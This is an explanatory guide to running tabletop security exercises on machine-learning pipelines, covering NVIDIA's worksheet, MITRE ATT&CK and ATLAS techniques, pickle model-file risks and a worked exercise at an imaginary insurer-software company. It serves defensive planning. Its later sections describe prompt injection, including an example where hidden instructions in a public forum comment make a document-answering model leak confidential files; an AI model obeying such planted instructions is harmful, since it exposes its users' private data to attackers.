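# Tabletop exercises for machine-learning development pipelines: mapping tools, locations and attacker techniques

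## What a tabletop exercise is and what a machine-learning pipeline contains

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of an imagined incident. The people who would respond to a real one hear what has gone wrong and say what they would do, without touching live systems. Security teams use these exercises to find out whether their plans for handling a break-in would work and whether the people in those plans know their roles.

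The method also suits the systems that produce machine-learning models. A model is a program that learns a task, such as recognising a face, from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Companies build models in a development pipeline, the linked systems that take a model from idea and data through training and deployment to retirement. In an exercise on a pipeline, players list the tools, note where each one runs and ask which attacker techniques (named ways of reaching an attacker's goal) would work against it. Then they trace how a breach of one tool would affect everything connected to it. The AI red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a worksheet for these exercises.

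### What happens in the room

*Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the format of a tabletop exercise. A session lasts two to eight hours. A facilitator tells the players a short story about a hypothetical incident, called the scenario, and asks the first question. The scenario is kept short because players given a long, detailed one tend to spend their time picking it apart and never get to the plan.

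The participants depend on the incident. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) lists a typical group: an incident commander who leads the response, security and network engineers, a communications officer, a lawyer who knows what the company has to disclose, and a senior leader who can make expensive decisions. An exercise on a development pipeline also needs the data scientists and engineers who run the pipeline. Grance and colleagues suggest seating people away from their teammates, and recommend that managers and operational staff practise separately before they practise together.

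During the discussion, the facilitator gives the players new pieces of information, called injects. The example in the NIST guide is a message that the van carrying the backup tapes is stuck in traffic and will arrive three hours late. Players can also get information by asking for it. In Hays and White's account, a player might propose searching the firewall logs for unusual outgoing traffic, and the facilitator then reveals what is in them. If the company keeps no such logs, the group has found a gap. If nobody asks, the players may finish the exercise without learning that the attacker had a second way in.

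The facilitator also has a list of discussion questions, written in advance to match the session's aims. Managers get questions about decisions and oversight, and operational staff get questions about procedure. In an exercise on a machine-learning pipeline, the facilitator might ask which models were trained on a suspect dataset and who has the authority to switch them off.

A note-taker records the answers. The *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists what to write down: who made each decision, what they decided, what prompted it, how they reached it and what came of it. The note-taker must not prompt the players or answer for them. Some exercises also have observers, who take no direct part. CISA's *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2024) allows them to ask questions or offer expertise.

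Practitioners hold a first debrief, which they call a hotwash, right after the exercise, while everyone is still in the room. Players say what went well, where they got stuck and which parts of the plan need changing. The organisers then write an after-action report, and CISA pairs it with an improvement plan that gives every corrective action a deadline and a responsible party. Without an improvement plan, the problems found in the exercise can easily go unfixed.

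### How it differs from a red-team test and a threat model

Discussion cannot show whether a system works. If a player says they would restore last week's model from backup, nobody at the table can tell whether the backup works. Grance and colleagues therefore reserve the word "test" for a measured check of a real system or component, such as cutting its power to see what happens.

In a red-team test, a team attacks real systems with permission. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, quote NIST's statement that such exercises "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems". A successful attack proves that a particular weakness can be exploited. A tabletop exercise can't prove that, but it shows who would notice the weakness, whom they would call, and whether that person has the authority to act.

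Red teaming and tabletop exercises were not always so clearly separated. Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. They argue that AI red teams now focus too narrowly on the flaws of individual models and should go back to questioning assumptions about the whole system, from inception to retirement. A good tabletop exercise does something close to this, and NVIDIA's red team lists tabletop exercises among the uses of its framework.

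A threat model is a structured document that describes what a system contains, who might attack it, how, and with what effect. One engineer can write it alone. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, from the industry body Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), puts threat modelling in the planning stage of a machine-learning project, before there is any model to attack. A threat model supplies believable scenarios for a tabletop exercise, and the players often know about things the document left out, such as a server that someone set up for a one-week experiment two years ago.

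### The eight lifecycle phases

NVIDIA divides the pipeline into eight lifecycle phases. The tools below are common examples, and many companies use others.

| Lifecycle phase | What happens | Typical tools | What passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Staff discuss what the model should do | Jira (tracks tasks), Confluence (holds shared documents) | Requirements |
| Data collection | Engineers gather data from public and private sources, and keep gathering it | Hugging Face (a public library of models and datasets), Amazon S3 (cloud storage) | Raw data |
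| Data processing | Engineers clean, label and reshape the data | Apache Airflow (schedules jobs), Apache Spark (handles large datasets) | A dataset ready for training |
| Model training | An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to fit the data | Jupyter (runs code in a browser), PyTorch (a library for building models) | A model file and a record of the training run |
| Model evaluation | The team measures accuracy, robustness and other qualities | MLflow (tracks experiments and stores models), TensorBoard (charts training runs) | An approved model |
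| Model deployment | Engineers put the model into a product, where it answers requests | Flask (a framework for web services), GitHub Actions (automates releases) | A running service and its logs |
| System monitoring | Staff watch the service, including the parts around the model | Prometheus (collects measurements), Grafana (displays them) | Performance records and new data |
| End-of-life | The team withdraws the system | MLflow (archives old versions), Okta (manages accounts, including closing them) | Archived files and lessons for a replacement |

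Each phase depends on the one before it, so a breach in one phase usually affects later ones. If an intruder alters the dataset during processing, training produces a faulty model. The model may well pass evaluation, because the team often tests it on part of the same altered data, in which case the team deploys the faulty model to customers. NVIDIA's remedy is privilege tiering, which gives each phase or layer its own credentials and access, so that an intruder who breaches one does not gain access to the next.

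OpenSSF draws the lifecycle as a loop, in which new data from a live service can automatically trigger retraining and redeployment. This keeps the model current, but it also means that a stranger who uses the service may supply its next round of training data. OpenSSF's version has nine stages but, unlike NVIDIA's, none for retirement. That omission matters for an exercise because a forgotten model may still have a working account and a copy of its training data.

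### Five attacks on models

NVIDIA names five kinds of attack on the model itself, and NIST (2025) describes all of them in its classification of attacks on machine learning.

In evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a deployed model makes an error. Researchers have printed patterned eyeglass frames that make a facial recognition system fail to recognize the wearer or mistake them for someone else.

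In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself so that the model learns something false or harmful. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users corrupted it, and Microsoft took it down less than 24 hours after its release.

Extraction means stealing a model by sending it many requests, for example through a paid prediction service, and using the responses to build a copy. The copy won't be numerically identical to the original, but it can perform about as well.

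An inversion attack uses a model to infer what its training data was like. For example, an attacker might use a model that recognises faces to produce an image that resembles someone in the training set. NIST notes that the method cannot directly recover the original pictures.

Membership inference is a narrower attack that determines whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones, and an attacker can use this difference to identify those examples. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease.

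An ordinary software flaw is a mistake in code or configuration, such as a server that accepts commands without a password, and fixing the mistake removes the flaw. The five attacks exploit the way models learn from data, so they can succeed even when the code and configuration are correct. Defences mostly make the attacks harder, and they have drawbacks. NIST reports that training a model on deceptive inputs makes it harder to fool but reduces its accuracy. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record, protects against membership inference, but it tends to reduce accuracy and doesn't guarantee protection against extraction. To repair a poisoned model, the team may have to find the bad examples and train it again.

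Intruders can combine ordinary security weaknesses with ones specific to machine learning. For example, someone who finds an unsecured storage account can poison the data in it.

### Why these pipelines are unusual to defend

Opening a model file can run a program. A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, but developers can save it with pickle, a built-in way of saving objects in Python, the main language of machine learning. Pickle stores an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. The computer carries out those instructions when someone loads the file, and they can call other functions on the machine. The author of a malicious file can therefore run commands on the computer of anyone who opens it. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

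Some file formats are safer than pickle. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes code-based formats like pickle, which hold instructions, from data-based formats, which restrict a file to fixed kinds of data. Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, is data-based. It allows only numerical data, so loading a Safetensors file cannot run code, as PyTorch's *Safetensors* page explains.

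Pickle is still in use, though. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, and those repositories drew more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found pickle in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The difference between the two figures does not measure a decline, because the first covers repositories of every age and the second only new ones.

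A team also cannot leave the problem to a scanner alone. PickleScan, a scanner that Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models in Qin and colleagues' trial. PyTorch has a restricted loader that refuses risky instructions, but Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled contained at least one model it would not load. Some libraries switch the loader off to keep their models working. NVIDIA proposes letting researchers use pickle during development but requiring production models to move to a format less prone to running code.

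The files matter more because many come from strangers. Hugging Face hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), and a team that starts from someone else's model inherits whatever its author put in it. Training data has the same weakness. NIST warns that attackers can manipulate the internet data used to train large models. In its machine-learning lifecycle, OpenSSF lists supply-chain attacks, which reach a company through the outside components it relies on, as a threat at every stage except monitoring.

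Many machine-learning tools suit a researcher's own machine or a trusted laboratory network, where a login screen would only get in the way. According to NVIDIA, MLflow doesn't require a login by default, TensorBoard has no login at all, and people often start Jupyter with its login turned off. NVIDIA argues that teams should know about the gap in TensorBoard and rely on the network to keep outsiders away, but it doesn't argue that TensorBoard needs a password. The network stops providing that protection if someone moves the tool somewhere more exposed.

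Responsibility for the pipeline is usually split between data scientists, who choose the datasets, download the models and start the servers, and security staff, who watch the network and respond to alerts. OpenSSF observes that data scientists and machine-learning engineers know much less about security, on average, than conventional software developers do. Security staff, in turn, know less about machine learning. An analyst who sees a training server sending out a large file at three in the morning may not know whether it is a theft or a scheduled job, and the data scientist who could tell may never see the alert.

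## NVIDIA's worksheet for tools, locations and techniques

NVIDIA's worksheet is the blank version of a larger diagram that the company's red team uses to organise its security work on machine-learning systems. *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (Pearce and Lucas, June 2023) presented both. The diagram has six layers, with company policy at the top and the internet at the bottom.

| Layer | What goes in it |
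|---|---|
| Governance, risk and compliance | The company's security requirements and the risks its managers want to hear about |
| Assessment areas | Four kinds of security work: reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities, and harm and abuse |
| Lifecycle phases | The eight stages from ideation to end-of-life |
| Technology stack | The tools that staff use to build and run models |
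| Corporate network | The company's other systems, such as office laptops and email |
| Internet | Outside services, and anything a stranger can reach |

NVIDIA cares less about which box each technology goes in than about having a box for every technology. Someone who finds a flaw in a training server can then identify the phase it affects and the policy it violates.

### The three risks and the four assessment areas

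NVIDIA's red team looks for three kinds of risk on behalf of governance, risk and compliance (GRC), the part of a company that sets security requirements and checks that staff meet them. Technical risk is the possibility that a weakness in software or a process lets someone compromise a machine-learning system. Reputational risk is the possibility that a model's performance or behavior reflects badly on the company. Compliance risk is the possibility that the system breaks a rule the company has to follow, such as the EU's data-protection law, leading to fines or lost business.

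NVIDIA compares the three kinds of risk to coloured lenses on one light, because each gives a different view of the same system. For example, suppose a company sells hospitals a model for reading lung scans. An intruder gets in through an unpatched server, copies the scans in the training set and changes some of their labels. The unpatched server is a technical risk. After the next round of training, the model starts to miss tumours, and the company's reputation suffers. The scans are also patient records, so the company may have to notify a regulator. An engineer who patches the server may think the incident is over while the company still has legal work to do.

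NVIDIA expects every system to meet the company's rules unless management has approved an exception. So when players discover a server that requires no login, the facilitator can ask who approved that.

The next layer holds the four assessment areas. (NVIDIA calls them assessment phases, which makes them easy to confuse with the lifecycle phases.) Reconnaissance means finding out what systems exist and how they connect, as an attacker would. Technical vulnerabilities are ordinary software flaws, and model vulnerabilities are the five attacks on models, from evasion to membership inference. Harm and abuse covers harmful uses of a model. It also covers models that are biased or unsuited to the place where the company uses them, so a problem in this area may involve no attacker. For example, a speech recogniser might fail for children because its makers trained it on adults.

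Each area usually has different experts. NVIDIA suggests that existing offensive security teams handle reconnaissance and technical vulnerabilities, machine-learning researchers model vulnerabilities, and responsible-AI teams harm and abuse. Its own red team prefers to have people with these skills on the same team or on neighbouring ones. NVIDIA reports that its security testers now contribute to academic papers and its data scientists get credit for finding software flaws.

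A tabletop exercise needs the same mixture of people, because many problems span several areas. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. If a program passes the model's output to a function that runs Python code, the attacker may be able to run commands on the server. A machine-learning researcher would notice that the model follows an outsider's instructions, and a security engineer would notice that the program runs unchecked code. Either could propose a fix the other had not considered.

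### Filling in the blank diagram

In NVIDIA's exercise, the team clears the diagram of the development process, fills in its own technologies, their locations and the attacker techniques that apply, and then works up and down the stack. Only three labels remain on the blank worksheet: technology stack, corporate network and internet.

Emptying the diagram matters because a standard picture encourages players to describe the standard pipeline. They will name the official evaluation tool if they see a box marked "model evaluation", but an empty page may remind them of the shared drive where colleagues actually swap model files.

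The players then list their tools and note whether each one runs in the development stack, elsewhere on the corporate network or on the internet. They should also record which account each tool uses and who owns that account. A copy of MLflow on a laptop and another on a shared server need separate entries, since different people can reach them. Players may well disagree about a tool's location, for example when a data scientist is sure that it is internal but a network engineer knows about a firewall rule that lets the public in.

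The team can take techniques from ATT&CK, which covers ordinary intrusions, and ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. Both are public catalogues from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and NVIDIA names both as sources for its reconnaissance work. NVIDIA also supplies seven short practice scenarios, with questions about whether a technical vulnerability seems to have caused the problem, whether it affects any machine-learning process, who is responsible for the models, and whether those people would know if someone had changed one.

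A team can record the answers in a table with one row for each tool. NVIDIA's drawing has no columns, but its instructions and questions supply most of them. A row for a Jupyter server might look like this:

| Tool | Location | Lifecycle phase | Attacker techniques | Assessment areas | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupyter, with its login turned off | Development stack: a shared training server, using the training account | Model training | Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK); Discover AI Artifacts and Poison Training Data (ATLAS) | Reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities | The data scientist who started it |

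### Following one tool up and down the stack

NVIDIA doesn't define "up" and "down", but the order of the layers suggests that players go up from a tool by asking which phase it serves, which kinds of security work a problem with it would need, and which of the three risks it would raise. They would then go down by asking what the tool runs on, who can reach it, and what an intruder could reach from there.

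The Jupyter server in the table has its login turned off, so anyone who can open the page can run any code on the machine. Moving up the diagram, the players place the server in the training phase and identify the missing login as a technical vulnerability. The training account can also change the training data, so an intruder could poison the next model, and the group needs a machine-learning researcher to explain how anyone would detect that. At the top of the diagram, the compliance officer asks what the data contains. If it includes customers' personal details, the company may have to tell them about a breach. The company's reputation is also at risk if a poisoned model has already reached those customers.

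The players work down through the layers, starting with the server. Data scientists may have left cloud-storage passwords in their notebooks, and other teams may run jobs on the same machine. The next layer is the corporate network, where the network engineer explains whether an ordinary office laptop can open the Jupyter page. If it can, an intruder needs only one employee to fall for a phishing email. At the internet layer, the players check whether the server is visible from outside and where it can send data.

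Players who go down turn the login back on, restrict the network and replace the passwords, while those who go up find out which models the server trained while the login was off and decide whether to withdraw them. A group that only goes down may secure the server but leave a poisoned model in use.

A breach in one phase can also spread sideways, to earlier phases as well as later ones. From the Jupyter server, an intruder could go back to the processed data or forward to the stored models awaiting evaluation.

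### Security boundaries and privilege tiering

A security boundary between phases checks what passes from one to the next. NVIDIA's example is its rule that pickle files stay in development. Before a model goes into production, the team converts it to a safer format such as ONNX, which many machine-learning tools can read. NVIDIA would prefer that nobody used pickle, and presents the rule as a compromise that lets research continue.

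The players can test such a boundary by asking who converts the file and on which machine. Converting a pickle file normally requires opening it, so a malicious file could do damage during the conversion unless that machine is isolated. Conversion also leaves the model's weights essentially unchanged, so a poisoned model will still be poisoned in ONNX, and the team has to catch that in evaluation.

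Privilege tiering limits what each account can do. The training account might be able to read the processed data but not change it, and the deployment account might be able to fetch an approved model but not replace it. Tiering also separates infrastructure layers, so access to the corporate network doesn't give access to the development stack. NVIDIA adds that tiering may stop an incident from spreading from one pipeline to another. Its advice also covers outside services, including two-factor login for Hugging Face accounts.

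Tools that work across several phases can let an intruder bypass the tiers. Apache Airflow, for example, may start the jobs that collect data, process it and train the model. If it starts them all with a single powerful account, an intruder who takes over Airflow gets past every tier at once. A facilitator can show this with an inject in which someone has stolen Airflow's password, and ask each player what the thief can now open. The answers often differ, and someone can check them against the real permissions after the session.

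### Choosing techniques from ATT&CK and ATLAS

ATT&CK sorts attackers' actions into tactics, which are goals such as stealing credentials, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those goals. Many techniques have narrower variants called sub-techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), version 20, released in October 2026, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems. It also covers 178 groups that attack such systems, so a company that knows which groups target its industry can start with the techniques they use.

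The catalogue changes often enough to make an old worksheet confusing. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April records that version 19, with 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques, split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. A team should record the version it used, because next year's players may otherwise look for a tactic that no longer exists.

ATLAS has the same structure and is growing faster. In September 2025 it had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), published in August by EC-Council, a company that certifies security professionals, cites MITRE for newer figures: 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The 170 appears to include sub-techniques, since CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* lists roughly 101 techniques in the 2026.05 release, or about 170 with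 sub-techniques. Counting techniques and sub-techniques together, ATLAS grew by about half in less than a year.

Together the two catalogues now have almost 900 techniques and sub-techniques, far too many for one session. The location column is a good place to start narrowing them down. ATLAS has a tactic called AI Model Access, which CyberDefenders explains as the level of access an attacker has to a model. This can range from only sending requests to a public service to holding the model's weights. For a public service, the players might discuss evasion and extraction. For a storage server inside the development stack, theft is more relevant, because an intruder who can copy the model file doesn't need to rebuild the model from its answers. ATLAS's other AI-specific tactic, AI Attack Staging, covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on, much of which happens on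 the attacker's own computers, where the company can't see it.

EC-Council matches 20 ATLAS techniques with defences. Five of the techniques fit a development pipeline particularly well, and players can place each one in a lifecycle phase.

| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | Where it fits | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish Poisoned Datasets | Puts altered data in a public collection | Data collection | Check data before use and keep a history of each dataset |
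| AI Supply Chain Compromise | Tampers with a model, package or tool that the company relies on | Data collection, model training | Verify signatures and keep a list of every component |
| User Execution | Tricks someone into opening a malicious model file or script | Model training | Require signed code and restrict which libraries can load |
| Discover AI Artifacts | Searches private systems for models and training data | Every phase that stores files | Control access and encrypt the files |
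| Exfiltration via AI Inference API | Draws out private information by sending a deployed model many requests | Model deployment | Limit requests and log them |

Standard names help during the exercise because a data scientist and a security analyst may describe the same attack in different words. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or turn the work into a box-ticking exercise. Going through a long list of techniques can also become box-ticking, so the team still has to decide which ones to spend time on.

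### Ranking the scenarios

MITRE gives each ATLAS technique a maturity level, which describes the evidence behind it. A technique is feasible if it has worked in a research or academic setting. It is demonstrated if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI. It is realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. By this definition, poisoning is realized because people used it to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

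*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that sorts the catalogue by maturity, which MITRE added to help users set priorities. A team that has time for one exercise should probably start with a realized technique that fits one of its tools, because the scenario is hard to dismiss as far-fetched and the published case may supply realistic details for the injects. Demonstrated techniques can come next. A feasible technique is worth an exercise when the damage would be severe, for example if a poisoned model could injure patients.

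Maturity is a rough guide, though. Companies don't always disclose attacks, so criminals may already be using a technique that MITRE marks as feasible. A realized technique may also be irrelevant to a particular company. For example, an attack that fooled a public chatbot is a poor scenario for a model that only reads measurements from the company's own sealed sensors.

A company can also look for techniques that many attacks share. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can decide and act without constant supervision. It matched attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS, drew the order of the steps and identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. A company can do this on a small scale with its own worksheet. If stolen credentials appear in eight rows out of ten, an exercise on stolen credentials will test more of the pipeline than one on a rare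 attack against a single model.

### Cisco's list of supply-chain threats

One competitor to ATLAS, the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025), catalogues 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. Its separate list of 22 supply-chain threats is the most useful part for a development pipeline.

| Group | Cisco's count | Threats |
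|---|---|---|
| Artefact and format vulnerabilities | 7 | Code that runs when someone loads a file; backdoors specific to one format; malicious templates or tokenizers (which prepare text for a model); hidden programs; abuse of compressed archives; altered metadata; inconsistent formats and poisoned arrays |
| Model manipulation and tampering | 5 | Poisoned training data; altered weights; malicious adapters (small add-ons that change a model); altered labels; altered snapshots |
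| Dependency and distribution compromise | 5 | Malicious packages; compromised registries; lookalike names; replaced or outdated dependencies; files swapped during an automated release |
| Operational and runtime threats | 5 | Code execution on loading; unauthorised system access; unauthorised network access or data theft; model extraction; hiding from detection; tampering with logs |

The list is more specific than ATLAS's broad heading, AI Supply Chain Compromise. Chang and colleagues also link each threat to file types, warning signs, a severity level and a defence, which would help someone filling in a row about downloaded models. The grouping is untidy in places. Cisco counts five threats in the last group but names six, and it puts code that runs when a file is loaded in two groups, once as a flaw in the file and once as something that happens on the machine.

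Chang and colleagues also compare their framework with others and give it full marks in all seven categories. They give ATLAS a "No" for coverage of multiple agents and their tools. That seems harsh, because MITRE had added several techniques involving agents' tools in September 2025, three months before Cisco's report. For most exercises, ATLAS is the better source of names because it has case studies and maturity levels. Cisco's list is a good supplement for any tool that downloads files or packages from outside.

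Cisco's advice on choosing techniques works with either catalogue. A team starts with the attacker objectives that matter most to its business, looks at recent attacks in its industry, and then identifies the techniques its current defences are least ready for. The team can't use MITRE's maturity levels for that last step, because the answer depends entirely on the company.

NIST is also revising its classification of attacks. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), sorts them by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The lifecycle stages would make it easy to match attacks with worksheet rows, but the draft is open for comments until 18 December 2026 and the final version may differ.

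### NVIDIA's later work on modelling attacks

NVIDIA's red team has since focused mostly on applications. Its *AI Red Team* page lists 16 posts from December 2024 to July 2026, most of them about language models or agents, which are programs in which a model plans and carries out tasks by itself. The post closest to the worksheet is *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, which divides an attack into five stages.

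In the recon stage, the attacker studies the application. In the poison stage, they plant malicious input where the model will read it. The hijack stage begins when the model reads that input and starts producing what the attacker wants. In the persist stage, the attacker makes the effect last, for instance by leaving the input in a shared database. Impact is the harm that follows outside the model, such as a leaked document or an unauthorised payment. With agents, an attacker can also repeat the process to reach other users and systems.

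NVIDIA works through an imaginary application that answers questions from a collection of documents, including confidential files and comments from a public forum. An attacker posts a comment containing hidden instructions, and the application adds it to the collection. Later, another user asks about the same subject. The model reads the comment along with the confidential files, follows the instructions and leaks the files. The company running the application could have prevented the leak by cleaning the comments before storing them, keeping public and confidential text apart when the model reads them, or removing links from the application's answers.

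The kill chain's stages are useful for writing injects because they put events in order. A facilitator can reveal one stage at a time and ask who would notice it and who could stop it. The worksheet doesn't put events in order, so the two work well together. The kill chain suits applications that read text from strangers, but ATT&CK better describes an intrusion in which someone logs in to a training server with a stolen password.

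### What the worksheet leaves out

The blank worksheet has no place to record how likely an attack is. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) shows one way to add this, by sorting 333 ATT&CK techniques into three tiers based on how many attackers are known to use each one and how hard it is to detect. A technique goes into the top tier if at least ten attackers use it, if at least six use it and ATT&CK lists no more than two sources of data that could reveal it, or if it is linked to a software flaw known from ransomware attacks. The middle tier contains other techniques with three to nine users, and the bottom tier contains the rest.

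This method works best for ordinary intrusions, where there are many known attackers to count. MITRE publishes links to ATLAS for only 33 of the 333 techniques, and the study inferred the rest. For attacks on models, a team may have to combine the maturity level with its own judgement.

The worksheet also omits the cost of recovering from an attack. "Poisoning" can appear in two rows, one for a small model that the team could retrain in an afternoon and the other for a model that took months to build. Chang and colleagues suggest asking which operations or data are most critical and how much risk the company will accept. An engineer can estimate the cost of retraining, but the senior leader in the exercise should decide how much risk to accept.

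The worksheet also includes very little about people. *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them* (Cheah, 2026) starts from four standard questions for threat modelling: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? A team can answer the first with a list of tools and locations, and ATLAS helps with the second. Cheah argues that a taxonomy alone is not enough, and the last two questions support this because answering them depends on someone taking responsibility. NVIDIA states that its method organises a company's processes but doesn't prescribe them, so the company must decide who responds to an incident and how quickly.

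Adding an owner to each row is a modest start. The owner should be a named person or a team with someone on call, because responders given only a department name such as "data science" wouldn't know whom to call at night. If the players can't agree on an owner, they have found a problem before the scenario begins.

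## A full exercise at an imaginary company

Slatewell is an imaginary company that sells software to home insurers. Its model estimates storm damage to roofs from photographs, and some insurers pay small claims based on that estimate alone. Slatewell's staff, its weaknesses and the events of the exercise are also invented, but the methods come from published guides.

### Twelve tools and seven worksheet rows

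Agnes, a security engineer, plans the exercise. She asks the people who run the pipeline to list their tools, and they name twelve.

Three of the locations belong to outsiders: a package index, a public website where engineers get free software libraries; a public model hub such as Hugging Face; and a labelling vendor, whose workers mark the damage in each photograph. Slatewell's data scientists write code on a notebook server. The photographs and labels are kept in a data lake, a large store for raw and processed data. A training cluster, a group of powerful computers, trains the models, and an experiment tracker records each run's settings and results.

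Finished model files go into an artifact bucket in cloud storage. Approved files move to a model registry, which holds the versions that may go to customers. A build runner automatically assembles each software release, installs the libraries the release needs, and puts the result on the inference server, which answers the insurers' requests. The last tool is monitoring.

Agnes fills in a worksheet row for each tool, using NVIDIA's method and technique names from ATT&CK and ATLAS. Seven of the rows look like this:

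| Tool | Location | Lifecycle phase | Attacker techniques | Assessment areas | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package index | Internet: public site, no account needed | Model training, model deployment | Supply Chain Compromise (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | Nobody |
| Public model hub | Internet: one login that the whole team shares | Data collection, model training | AI Supply Chain Compromise, User Execution (ATLAS) | Technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities | Imran, data scientist |
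| Labelling vendor | Internet: the vendor's own systems, with an account that writes to the data lake | Data processing | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK); Poison Training Data (ATLAS) | Model vulnerabilities, harm and abuse | Carys, data engineer |
| Notebook server | Development stack: personal accounts, with saved passwords for other tools | Data processing, model training | Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK); Discover AI Artifacts (ATLAS) | Reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities | Imran |
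| Experiment tracker | Development stack: an account that can overwrite files in the artifact bucket | Model training, model evaluation | Valid Accounts (ATT&CK); Discover AI Artifacts (ATLAS) | Reconnaissance, technical vulnerabilities | Stefan, machine-learning engineer |
| Build runner | Development stack: a release account that writes to the registry and the inference server | Model deployment | Supply Chain Compromise, Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK) | Technical vulnerabilities | Moira, infrastructure engineer |
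| Inference server | Internet-facing: a service account | Model deployment | Exfiltration via AI Inference API (ATLAS) | Technical vulnerabilities, model vulnerabilities | Stefan |

The vendor's row includes harm and abuse because labellers who have mostly seen tiled roofs may misjudge thatched ones.

The package index has no owner. Everybody at Slatewell installs software from it, but nobody had thought of it as one of the company's tools. OpenSSF's list of the staff who work on each pipeline stage includes a product security engineer at all nine stages. The list helps Agnes decide whom to invite, but in the worksheet she names one person per tool.

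### Where a breach could spread

Agnes then draws the tools on a whiteboard, with an arrow from tool A to tool B if an intruder who controls A could use it to change what B stores, runs or reports.

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Package index | Notebook server, build runner | Both install libraries from it |
| Public model hub | Notebook server | Data scientists open downloaded models there |
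| Labelling vendor | Data lake | The vendor uploads its labels directly |
| Notebook server | Data lake, experiment tracker, training cluster | Notebooks contain passwords for all three |
| Data lake | Training cluster | The cluster trains on whatever is in the lake |
| Experiment tracker | Artifact bucket | The tracker's account can overwrite model files |
| Training cluster | Artifact bucket, data lake | Training jobs save models in the bucket and processed data in the lake |
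| Artifact bucket | Model registry | Model files move across after evaluation |
| Build runner | Model registry, inference server | The release account can write to both |
| Model registry | Inference server | The server loads the approved model |
| Inference server | Monitoring | Monitoring relies on the server's own records |

Most of the arrows follow the order of the pipeline, but the one from the training cluster to the data lake goes backwards.

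Some arrows cover changes that would be hard to spot. In one of OpenSSF's examples, an attacker edits the file that sets how much training data comes from each source, changing an even split between two sources to 70/30 in favour of the less reliable one. The records themselves don't change, so checking them reveals nothing wrong. At Slatewell, anyone with a data scientist's notebook password could make this edit.

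To measure how far a breach could spread, Agnes starts at one tool and ticks every tool its arrows point to. She repeats this from each ticked tool until there is nothing new to tick. From the experiment tracker, she ticks the artifact bucket, the registry, the inference server and monitoring, which makes four. From the labelling vendor, she ticks the data lake, the cluster and the same four tools, which makes six. The cluster also points back to the lake, which she has already counted.

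The notebook server reaches seven other tools and the model hub reaches eight. The package index reaches nine, all except the hub and the vendor.

### Adding a signature check

Stefan proposes a defence in which the tester signs each model after evaluation and the registry refuses any file from the artifact bucket without a valid signature. A digital signature shows who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. OpenSSF recommends signing models, and points out that signatures only work if someone or something verifies them.

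The check removes the whiteboard arrow from the bucket to the registry. Agnes counts again, then tries another change that stops the build runner from installing anything from the public package index.

| Entry point | Other tools within reach | With the signature check | With the check and no arrow from the index to the build runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package index | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Public model hub | 8 | 5 | 5 |
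| Notebook server | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Labelling vendor | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Experiment tracker | 4 | 1 | 1 |

An intruder who gets in through the package index bypasses the signature check, because the build runner installs packages from the index and has its own account on the registry and the inference server.

The check is still worth having, because without it all five entry points, not just the package index, would lead to the inference server and from there to the insurers. But Slatewell's staff could easily have added the check, seen that it blocked the route they had in mind, and assumed that nobody could now tamper with a model in use.

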